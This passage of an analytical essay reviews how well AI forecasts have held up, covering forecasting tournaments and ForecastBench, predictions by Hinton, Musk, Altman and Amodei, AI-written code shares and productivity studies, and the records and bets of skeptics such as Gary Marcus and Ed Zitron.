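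Accuracy varied by subject. Counting partial successes as half, predictions from 2018 to 2024 about products and company behavior scored 75%, those about research scored 63%, and those about hardware scored 44%. Investment and geopolitics each scored 38%, with only four predictions apiece. The report says its misses were usually wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until 2022. One of its worst recent misses was a skeptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade because the robots had not found a market. Investors kept funding them anyway.

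### An early sign from a standing panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to track how opinions change, which tournaments held every few years can't do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with superforecasters and the public. Most of the panel's questions haven't been resolved, so it has little track record yet, but one question already allows an early comparison.

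The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median predictions for when AI would beat superforecasters, from a survey published in February 2026: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

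Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. The objection is fair, but the gap has also narrowed in contests where people and AI answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points per question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI also took first place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026.

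None of this settles the panel's question, which is about AI pulling ahead rather than drawing level. If AI pulls clearly ahead in 2027, all three groups will have predicted too late a date. The superforecasters will have been closest, even though they underestimated AI more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

### When trend lines fail

In the 2022 tournament, extrapolating the trend was as accurate as any forecast the participants made. The 2025 survey suggests this was because people who departed from a trend usually had a sensible argument for doing so, but could seldom tell from it how far to depart. For example, a test's difficulty may be a reason to predict scores below the trend, but it doesn't show how far below, and the test had been just as hard while scores were rising.

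Trend extrapolation needs a trend, and a new benchmark doesn't have one. The 2021 forecasters had this problem with MATH. Three years later, FrontierMath was less than two months old when its best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. One Epoch AI researcher read too much into that jump and expected the score to pass 50% in 2025, which it did not.

Extrapolating a trend can also fail because the rate of change can itself change. Many respondents to the 2025 survey assumed that AI companies' revenue would continue to double or triple each year. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains part of their error. But tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The respondents who followed the trend most closely were therefore too low, and a skeptic who expected growth to slow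 would have been even further off.

### How few separate tests there are

The sets above contain several hundred questions, but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. For example, the experts in the 2022 tournament gave each of the four AI outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were unrelated, they would favor the experts' view of AI by the product of these factors, about 65 to 1. But all four came true largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Treated as a single event, they favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, based on the average probabilities. The right figure is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower end.

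Most of the questions are also about benchmarks, because a benchmark produces a number that everyone can agree on. Cotra says she chose the tasks on her own list partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI as well. Engineering objections mostly rest on whether a system works dependably for months and whether a business can do without the person who checks it, and the surveys have few questions about either.

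The time spans are short too. The longest-range forecasts that have been properly scored are from 2016 and looked ahead about five and a half years. Most of the others looked ahead two years or less. The original evidence for superforecasters' skill covers less than a year. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which the Hindustan Times article describes, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good over long periods, and found none either way.

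The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. For one of them, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%.

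## What became of the boldest dated predictions about AI?

Most people who argue about AI cite the predictions they remember and seldom cite tournament results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of what the site calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, the site had graded five. The correct prediction was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The four wrong ones were Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, Elon Musk's about machines smarter than any person, Sam Altman's about agents, and Dario Amodei's about computer code.

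One in five is a poor record, but lists like this make forecasters look worse than they are. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Famous misses are also more likely to be listed. If forecasters were right half the time, but a miss were four times as likely as a hit to be listed, only 20% of the listed predictions would be right.

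Bold predictions that come true are also easy to forget. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by that spring a Claude model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. He was right, at least about capability, but his prediction isn't among the ledger's eleven. The four misses illustrate several ways bold forecasts fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

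### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Radiologists raised the long-tail objection. They said each program of the time had learned to look for one kind of finding, such as a lung nodule. A scan can show hundreds of others, many of them rare, and a radiologist has to notice those too.

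AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction wrong because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. A health policy institute expects the supply to grow another 25.7% by 2055 and the shortage to continue.

These figures are good evidence against Hinton's advice. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored him in 2016 would have qualified just as his deadline arrived, when radiologists were in short supply. But Hinton based his advice on a forecast about how well software would read scans, and the number of radiologists doesn't test that forecast. He was wrong to treat it as a forecast about jobs, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. Hospitals could keep hiring them even if software read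 many kinds of scan better than people do.

### Smarter than any single human

Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* judges this "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to score. At the end of 2025, the best models could answer more questions about law and chemistry than any one person and could solve olympiad problems, yet agents built on similar models got stuck on ordinary websites.

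Marcus objected that models could not do a wide range of things dependably. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would, by the end of the year, solve more than four of the tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet. He was right. According to the review, AI could perhaps manage one, a test of reading comprehension.

Musk did not say what a machine would have to do to fulfil his 2024 prediction, so nobody can say how late it is. He supplied a definition in 2025, when he said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". By that definition, the 2025 date clearly failed, and the 2026 date will almost certainly fail too. AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026, but OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of one ordinary kind of programming job that autumn.

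### The agents that were to join the workforce

In January 2025 Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. His colleague Kevin Weil said the agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. In his best example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Marcus told him that companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said more mildly that the industry had overpredicted, and that this would be the decade of the agent rather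 than the year.

The agent's trouble with the menu is a good example of a reliability problem. An agent like this typically looks at a picture of the screen, chooses where to click and then looks at a new picture, so it can fail repeatedly if a menu closes or scrolls in between. But this was one agent on one site, and the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer jobs, roughly tripled that year. Despite that large gain in capability, the best system still failed at more than a quarter of the jobs, a failure rate that employers would not accept for long from an office assistant.

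Newport was right about paperwork and hotels, but he was too hard on Altman in one respect. He treats Anthropic's Claude Code as an achievement of earlier years that led the industry to wrongly expect similar agents for other work. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a month after Altman's forecast. Its success was therefore part of the forecast's outcome, and it matters because programming is a large profession. Altman also wrote "may", and a miss counts heavily against his judgment if he meant a chance of nine in ten but only slightly if he meant one in three.

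By late 2026 agents could do far more, though still not dependably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for starting that training and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

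People outside engineering use AI agents too. According to OpenAI, its average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI-generated text through its agent Codex rather than a chatbot. This figure measures use and doesn't show whether the legal work improved.

These agents have joined the workforce at the companies that make them, but they mostly need supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over a six-month period, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that some work that looks finished contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for somebody to answer them, according to Business Today's *Is AI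 squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

### Ninety percent of the code

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." That put the deadline at September 2025. He also said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code, and that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. People who quote him often leave out the "may" and the part about programmers.

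He did not say whose code he meant. For the industry as a whole, the forecast was badly wrong. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it that autumn, the chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached real products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but no better estimate was close to 90%.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis from autumn 2025, gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt and considers only his own company. Even there, the answer depends on what counts as code. The analysis estimates that AI wrote about half of the merged lines at Anthropic (those added to the shared code that colleagues use or customers run), and around 90% on a minority of teams. If the count includes all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, the share was probably closer to 90%.

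Amodei defended his prediction twice. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought he had been wrong only because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

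His point about jobs is fair, because predicting that AI will write the code is different from predicting layoffs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that a company in this position usually needs as many engineers or more. But this doesn't answer the criticism that the number was wrong. Some figures in the 70% to 90% range would make the forecast false, and the best outside estimate for merged code was lower still.

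Anthropic has since published more careful figures. It says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code came out and more than 80% by May 2026. It says its leaders' higher estimates had included scripts and experiments. In October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and reported in its prospectus that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and that the figure also advertises a product Anthropic sells. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds figures for Google and from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the company Sonar.

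| What counts as the code | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in autumn | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% in autumn | More than 80% in May |
| "Contributions" at Anthropic | No figure | More than 90% in September |
| New code at Google | 50% in autumn | 75% in April |
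| Code by professionals in Sonar's survey | 42% on average, including code AI helped with | No figure |

The engineering objection in 2025 was that AI's code was too poor for serious projects. One programmer with more than twenty years' experience, commenting on the autumn analysis, thought even 50% was far too high and described AI-written software in which three-quarters of the functions were unused. That objection did not last long at Anthropic. Output per engineer began to rise when Claude could run its code, and so find its own errors, instead of only suggesting text for someone to paste. Many staff there now consider Claude's code about as good as their colleagues'.

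### How much is 90% of the code worth?

Another objection, that lines of code are a poor measure of work, has held up better. *2025 in AI predictions* calls Amodei's forecast "false in the relevant sense" for this reason. That is a little unfair, since lines are the most natural way to measure "the code", but most people wanted to know how much of the work AI would do.

A high share need not mean that AI has replaced any human effort. If engineers write 100 lines a day as before, and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share is 90% and the engineers are as busy as ever. Even when AI does take over the typing, the benefit is limited by everything else in the job. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code. If that took no time at all, the engineer would finish 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as much work. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of this size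 in 2025, when they said Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

The gains are probably larger now. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) suggests this is because some of the new code may be so trivial that it is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If seven of every eight lines were like that, eight times the code would be worth only 1.35 to 2.4 times as much. The prospectus puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are unlikely to have become five times as useful over one summer, and because the figure is an average, a few people running many agents could account for much of the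 increase.

Measuring AI's effect directly has also become harder. METR (2026) had been timing programmers with and without AI, but by February many were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without it. The programmers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would tend to make the experiment underestimate AI's effect.

In October 2026 Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard published a study that measured finished products as well as code. They used records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026 to compare each company before and after it adopted AI coding agents. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports that the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging them. The rate at which they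 completed whole features did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Chen and Stratton blame code review. The average time to merge a proposed change rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and reviewers sent back almost twice the share of changes for correction. With 23% more requests, each open 49% longer, about 83% more would be waiting at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). But an extra three and a half days would not by itself reduce how many features a company finishes in a year. The delay matters more as a sign that reviewers had reached their limit. Some of the added code may also never have been meant for new features.

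Other studies are less discouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that successive AI tools together raised the number of releases by 30%, though they raised the number of saved changes by 180%. Quartz (2026) points out that code may take months to ship, so delay could explain some of the gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that ordered its programmers to double their merged changes, which they eventually did. The added changes contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, and the company did not have to undo them more often. However, its human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

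The Harvard study is strong evidence that by early 2026 more code had not yet led to much more software at ordinary companies. But many of the companies it covered had adopted agents only recently, and its data end before the release of the past eight months' models. The study is stronger evidence against Altman's claim about companies' output than against Amodei's, which was only about who writes the code.

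### Late by months or by decades

If "contributions" roughly means merged lines, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic between May and September 2026, 8 to 12 months after his deadline. The autumn 2025 analysis expected it to take 9 to 15 months in all, but it took 14 to 18, so the critic was also slightly too optimistic. Hinton's implied forecast that hospitals would stop needing new radiologists is five years past its first date, and it could be decades late if the supply projections are right.

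Calling a prediction "missed" hides this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone making plans. A student who chose a career in 2025 assuming Amodei was right would have been only a year off about who writes the code, while one who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up a secure profession.

But a short delay can still be a large error in proportion. Amodei allowed six months at most, and the milestone took 2.3 to 3 times as long. Simon allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, and it took forty, four times as long. In March 2025 Amodei's company, Anthropic, said that by late 2026 or early 2027 it expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. That was at most about 22 months away. If this forecast runs late by the same factor as the one about code, it will come true between mid-2029 and autumn 2030. One earlier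 forecast is far too little to establish such a factor, so this only illustrates how the same proportional error can mean a delay of months for a short forecast and years for a longer one.

Redwood Research gave Anthropic's larger forecast a 6% chance. It worked out that, for the forecast to come true, AI would by September 2026 have had to complete about 90% of engineering tasks that take a person a few weeks. OpenAI's October figure for tasks of four to eight hours was much lower, at 35%, though the two companies' tasks may differ.

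### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a general reason why forecasts like Altman's fail. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the technology does. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks.

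Radiology and the Harvard study both fit this argument well. The companies in the study had agents that could write code, but they had not changed their review process. Anyone who had considered in January 2025 how quickly companies reorganize would have doubted Altman's date, even without knowing about engineering problems such as drop-down menus.

One reply is that slow code review is partly a technical problem. Reviewers took longer because they sent back more of the code, so review would speed up without any reform if agents made fewer mistakes. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton themselves expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if this happens, though their data don't show it yet. Software may also take over more of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have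 caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service.

Institutions also adapt at very different speeds. Anthropic went from almost no AI-written code to more than 80% in about fifteen months, and OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters took up agents later than its engineers but switched much faster. AI companies can improve their models whether or not hospitals and banks have reorganized, so slow institutions are a weak objection to forecasts about capability, though a strong one to forecasts about the whole economy. Even Anthropic, the company that adapted fastest, says that human review has become a bottleneck, which gives Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan some support.

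Later data from the companies in the Harvard study could help settle this. If review times fall as the models improve, while staffing and rules stay the same, unreliable code was the main obstacle. If reviewers still take ten days over code that rarely needs correcting, the organization was the obstacle.

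## How accurate have the skeptics' own predictions been?

Like Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus publishes numbered predictions and later reports how they turned out. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus listed 25 for 2025, 17 with "high confidence", six with medium and two with low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, but didn't say which one had failed. That is 94%, about twice the self-reported success rate of the State of AI Report.

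Many of the seventeen predictions were very safe. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over AI would continue, that power consumption would rise, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Hardly anyone predicted the opposite. Few people besides Musk disputed even his headline prediction, that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Metaculus's *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put the chance of AGI that year at 4%, although that figure dates from October, when little of the year was left.

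Other predictions overlap. Marcus predicted separately that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue to "haunt" generative AI, and that agents would be far from reliable. If engineers had made language models dependable in 2025, all four predictions would have failed together, so their success is closer to one correct prediction than to four. A reader commenting on Marcus's list rewrote it as the work of an AI enthusiast, with the line "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!", and so showed how little some of the predictions ruled out.

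A few of the predictions were risky. Marcus's forecast about agents held up better than Altman's suggestion, made at about the same time, that agents might join the workforce in 2025. Marcus was also right about how few of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage would be done by AI that year. A count of sixteen out of seventeen gives these forecasts the same weight as the one about copyright lawsuits. A Brier score would have the same problem. Someone who gave every prediction on the list a 95% chance would have scored about 0.055, which is excellent, but an AI enthusiast who agreed with the list would have scored just as well.

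The count also leaves out the eight less confident predictions. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In his review of that year, Marcus wrote that valuations might still go up before they fell, so by his own account this had not clearly happened. He does report some misses. Looking back on 2024, he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

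### Turning a prediction around

Marcus had made the stronger claim that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money". He had expected seven to ten models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, no massive advance, price wars, very little "moat" (lasting advantage over competitors), no robust solution to hallucinations, modest lasting adoption by companies, and modest profits split seven to ten ways. Oliver Habryka, who heads a nonprofit that runs discussion forums, checked the predictions at Marcus's request.

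Habryka wrote down the opposite of each of Marcus's seven predictions and asked which version described the year better. For example, the opposite of "seven to ten GPT-4 level models" is "fewer than seven, or more than ten". To choose between them, he used Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least as much computing power as GPT-4, although computing power is only a rough guide to ability. The list had more than 20 models from more than ten companies, so the opposite fitted better. Habryka still gave Marcus 0.35 of a point because the prediction was "pointing at something real". He gave the seven predictions a total of 3.25, and thought a score of four was defensible and five a stretch.

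Marcus called this very uncharitable. He said that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear there would soon be many. He correctly predicted that the number would grow, but it exceeded his range. Another participant pointed out that predicting "seven or more" would have won him the point.

Marcus and Habryka disagreed most about Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Habryka considered these the biggest advance in years. Marcus replied that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he deserved credit for saying it was not. The evidence supports him on this, since in January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before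 2025. But his prediction was about a massive advance, and GPT-5 was only his example. If OpenAI had called its first reasoning model GPT-5, his case would have been much weaker, even though the technology would have been the same.

Comparing a prediction with its opposite helps expose empty predictions, because a forecast is uninformative if nobody would have defended the opposite. This works less well when the opposite can be defined in several ways. Habryka took the opposite of Marcus's "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. By that definition he marked Marcus wrong, since almost every company was trying AI. Marcus replied that trying a product is different from adopting it. A year in which most companies experimented with AI but few relied on the results doesn't fit either the prediction or Habryka's opposite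 well.

### Scoring 2,218 claims by machine

Seven predictions are a small sample. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt tried to score everything Marcus had written on the subject. He extracted 2,218 claims he considered testable from the 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter since May 2022, and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and that Marcus's specific, technical claims were his most accurate.

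Goldblatt gave some results by subject in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. The evidence supported 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble. Marcus did worst on the claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which he repeated more often as the evidence against it grew.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a claim can also be partly right or still open. The evidence contradicted 41% of the bubble claims, but it did not necessarily confirm the other 59%. The 63 bubble claims are also not separate predictions, since a single market crash would make most of them look right at once.

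The method has serious weaknesses, and Goldblatt admits most of them. Claude scored each claim using its own judgment, and the published data include its verdicts but no reasons or sources. The ChatGPT run, which served as a cross-check, grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation, where companies are unlikely to admit that their products don't work. No person verified the scores. One critic in the discussion found that many "supported" claims were trivial, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The scores that support Marcus also come from language models, so they deserve less trust if he is right that such models are unreliable.

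Goldblatt acknowledged that the data were preliminary. They still help show which subjects deserve a proper review, and the gap between the results for hallucinations and for bubbles is consistent with what Marcus says about himself.

### Zitron and the dying companies

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes angrily about the AI industry, has a much worse record. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed his predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread and ones that no outcome could prove wrong. He found that the rest had generally failed and that the reasoning behind them was also wrong.

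In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Growth also sped up at Microsoft and Google's parent company. Zitron's evidence for Meta's decline was an outside estimate of Facebook's users that disagreed with most other estimates. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini went on to reach 750 million.

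In 2024 Zitron also argued on engineering grounds that hallucinations were as low as they would ever get, so AI could not improve much beyond that year's level. Luu had pointed out the same year that a programmer could get fairly good code by running a model in a loop until its program compiled and passed its tests. The model still made things up, but the loop caught many of the errors, so hallucinations limited what people could build with the model less than Zitron had assumed.

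A critic on Reddit unfairly listed Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months as a failure. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu did not count the forecast as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

The review is one person's work, and Luu plainly has no patience with Zitron. He expects it to contain errors and has already corrected one, after a reader noticed that a prediction he had linked to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. The predictions ChatGPT chose may not be representative. But the revenue figures are easy to check and don't depend on Luu's opinion of Zitron.

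Optimists, like skeptics, sometimes grade their own side's predictions generously. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but when Luu checked the same predictions in 2022, he put the figure at 7%.

### Claims about faults and claims about collapse

In these reviews, technical claims did better than commercial ones, partly because they were easier to make. A prediction that models will still hallucinate comes true if a fault anyone can already see lasts another year, whereas predicting when the bubble will burst requires knowing when investors will change their minds.

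Skeptics also did badly on technical matters when they predicted that the technology itself would stop improving. Zitron's 2024 prediction of a ceiling was as clearly wrong as his forecasts about Meta. Marcus's warning that scaling would run out is harder to judge. He says comments from industry insiders confirmed it in late 2024. One participant in the discussion around *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* agreed that scaling would run out at some point, but thought it clearly had not yet. By then, developers had added a second kind of training, in which models practice on problems and learn from the results, so each side could explain the next improvement in its own way.

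Marcus's "not this year" forecasts have mostly come true, as one would expect if most large changes take longer than a year. Their accuracy is much weaker evidence about whether the same changes will happen within ten years.

### Five tests for 2029

Bets are a better guide to what skeptics believe, because both sides must agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk came with five tests. In 2029, he predicted, AI would still be unable to do the following:

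1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer such questions about it, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert.
5. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

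Marcus would lose his bet if AI passed three of its tests. In June 2024, two years after offering the bet, he added that a single system had to pass all three, since three separate systems would not count as general. This is a reasonable reading of "general", but it made the bet harder to win against him. The added requirement leaves open whether a language model that uses a separate proof checker is one system or two.

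Forecasters thought Gary Marcus would probably lose the bet he offered Elon Musk. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, with 99% for reading a novel and 90% for converting proofs. Musk never took the bet. Marcus says he has since offered Musk two $1 million bets, over Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026, and got no reply to either.

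### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

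If *p* is the chance that AI manages eight, Brundage breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*). He should therefore have accepted these terms only if he thought *p* was higher than 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, with the winner choosing where his own money goes. This doesn't change the calculation if they would have given the money away anyway, because Brundage would still direct $2,000 more if he wins and $20,000 less if he loses.

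A note added to the bet says that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. This is right because the terms favored Marcus if he thought AI had even a 10% chance of falling short. Forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 83% chance of winning in January 2025 and 85.5% by October. They also expected him to lose on the 2029 tests. These forecasts don't conflict, because the later bet, with Brundage, has an earlier deadline, a higher threshold and much harder tasks.

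A panel of judges will decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The last column below is therefore an estimate.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Disputed |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
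| Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without hallucinations | Disputed |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Disputed |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Disputed |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Disputed |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Unmet |
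| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Unmet |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Reading a novel is the easiest task to concede to AI. According to a review of predictions for 2025, AI could perhaps already do this, and models have improved since. A movie is harder because the system must follow pictures and sound as well as words, and the judges must decide how it could show that it knows when to laugh.

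AI systems are also close to converting written proofs into machine-checkable form. In March 2026, the Hacker News front page linked to a paper on 130,000 lines of machine-checkable topology, with a title that included the question of whether such conversion was now simple and cheap for everyone. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the bet's original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. The test is still strict, because a system must convert all 20 papers, drawn from different fields. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and a system would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing.

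AI can write enough code. *AI #169*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reported in 2026 that Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had been completely rewritten in nine days, a job of more than a million lines. Luu describes getting a new text-search engine, with its own compiler, in minutes of his own time, and estimates that it would once have cost more than $1 million. But the bet requires bug-free code and a non-expert user. Luu is an expert, and a rewrite starts from a program that already shows what the new one should do. If bugs occur independently, a 10,000-line program needs a rate below one bug per 14,400 lines to have a better-than-even chance of containing none, and few human programmers would meet that standard.

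Whether AI can write the bet's obituaries and briefs depends on whether it can avoid hallucinating. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that machines still make things up, unlike people. The bet's generous budget helps Brundage, because a system could look up every case and check every date before submitting its work. Luu's experience suggests that such checks help a careful writer but don't guarantee accuracy. When he had ChatGPT and Claude fact-check his review, both found real errors, though ChatGPT also flagged jokes as mistakes. He called the checks "halfway decent", having found them nearly useless a year earlier.

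The best evidence on video games is that AI had finished a Pokémon game without special help by August 2026, as Ajeya Cotra noted. This does not establish that AI can master almost any new game within hours, because advice on playing Pokémon is widely available online.

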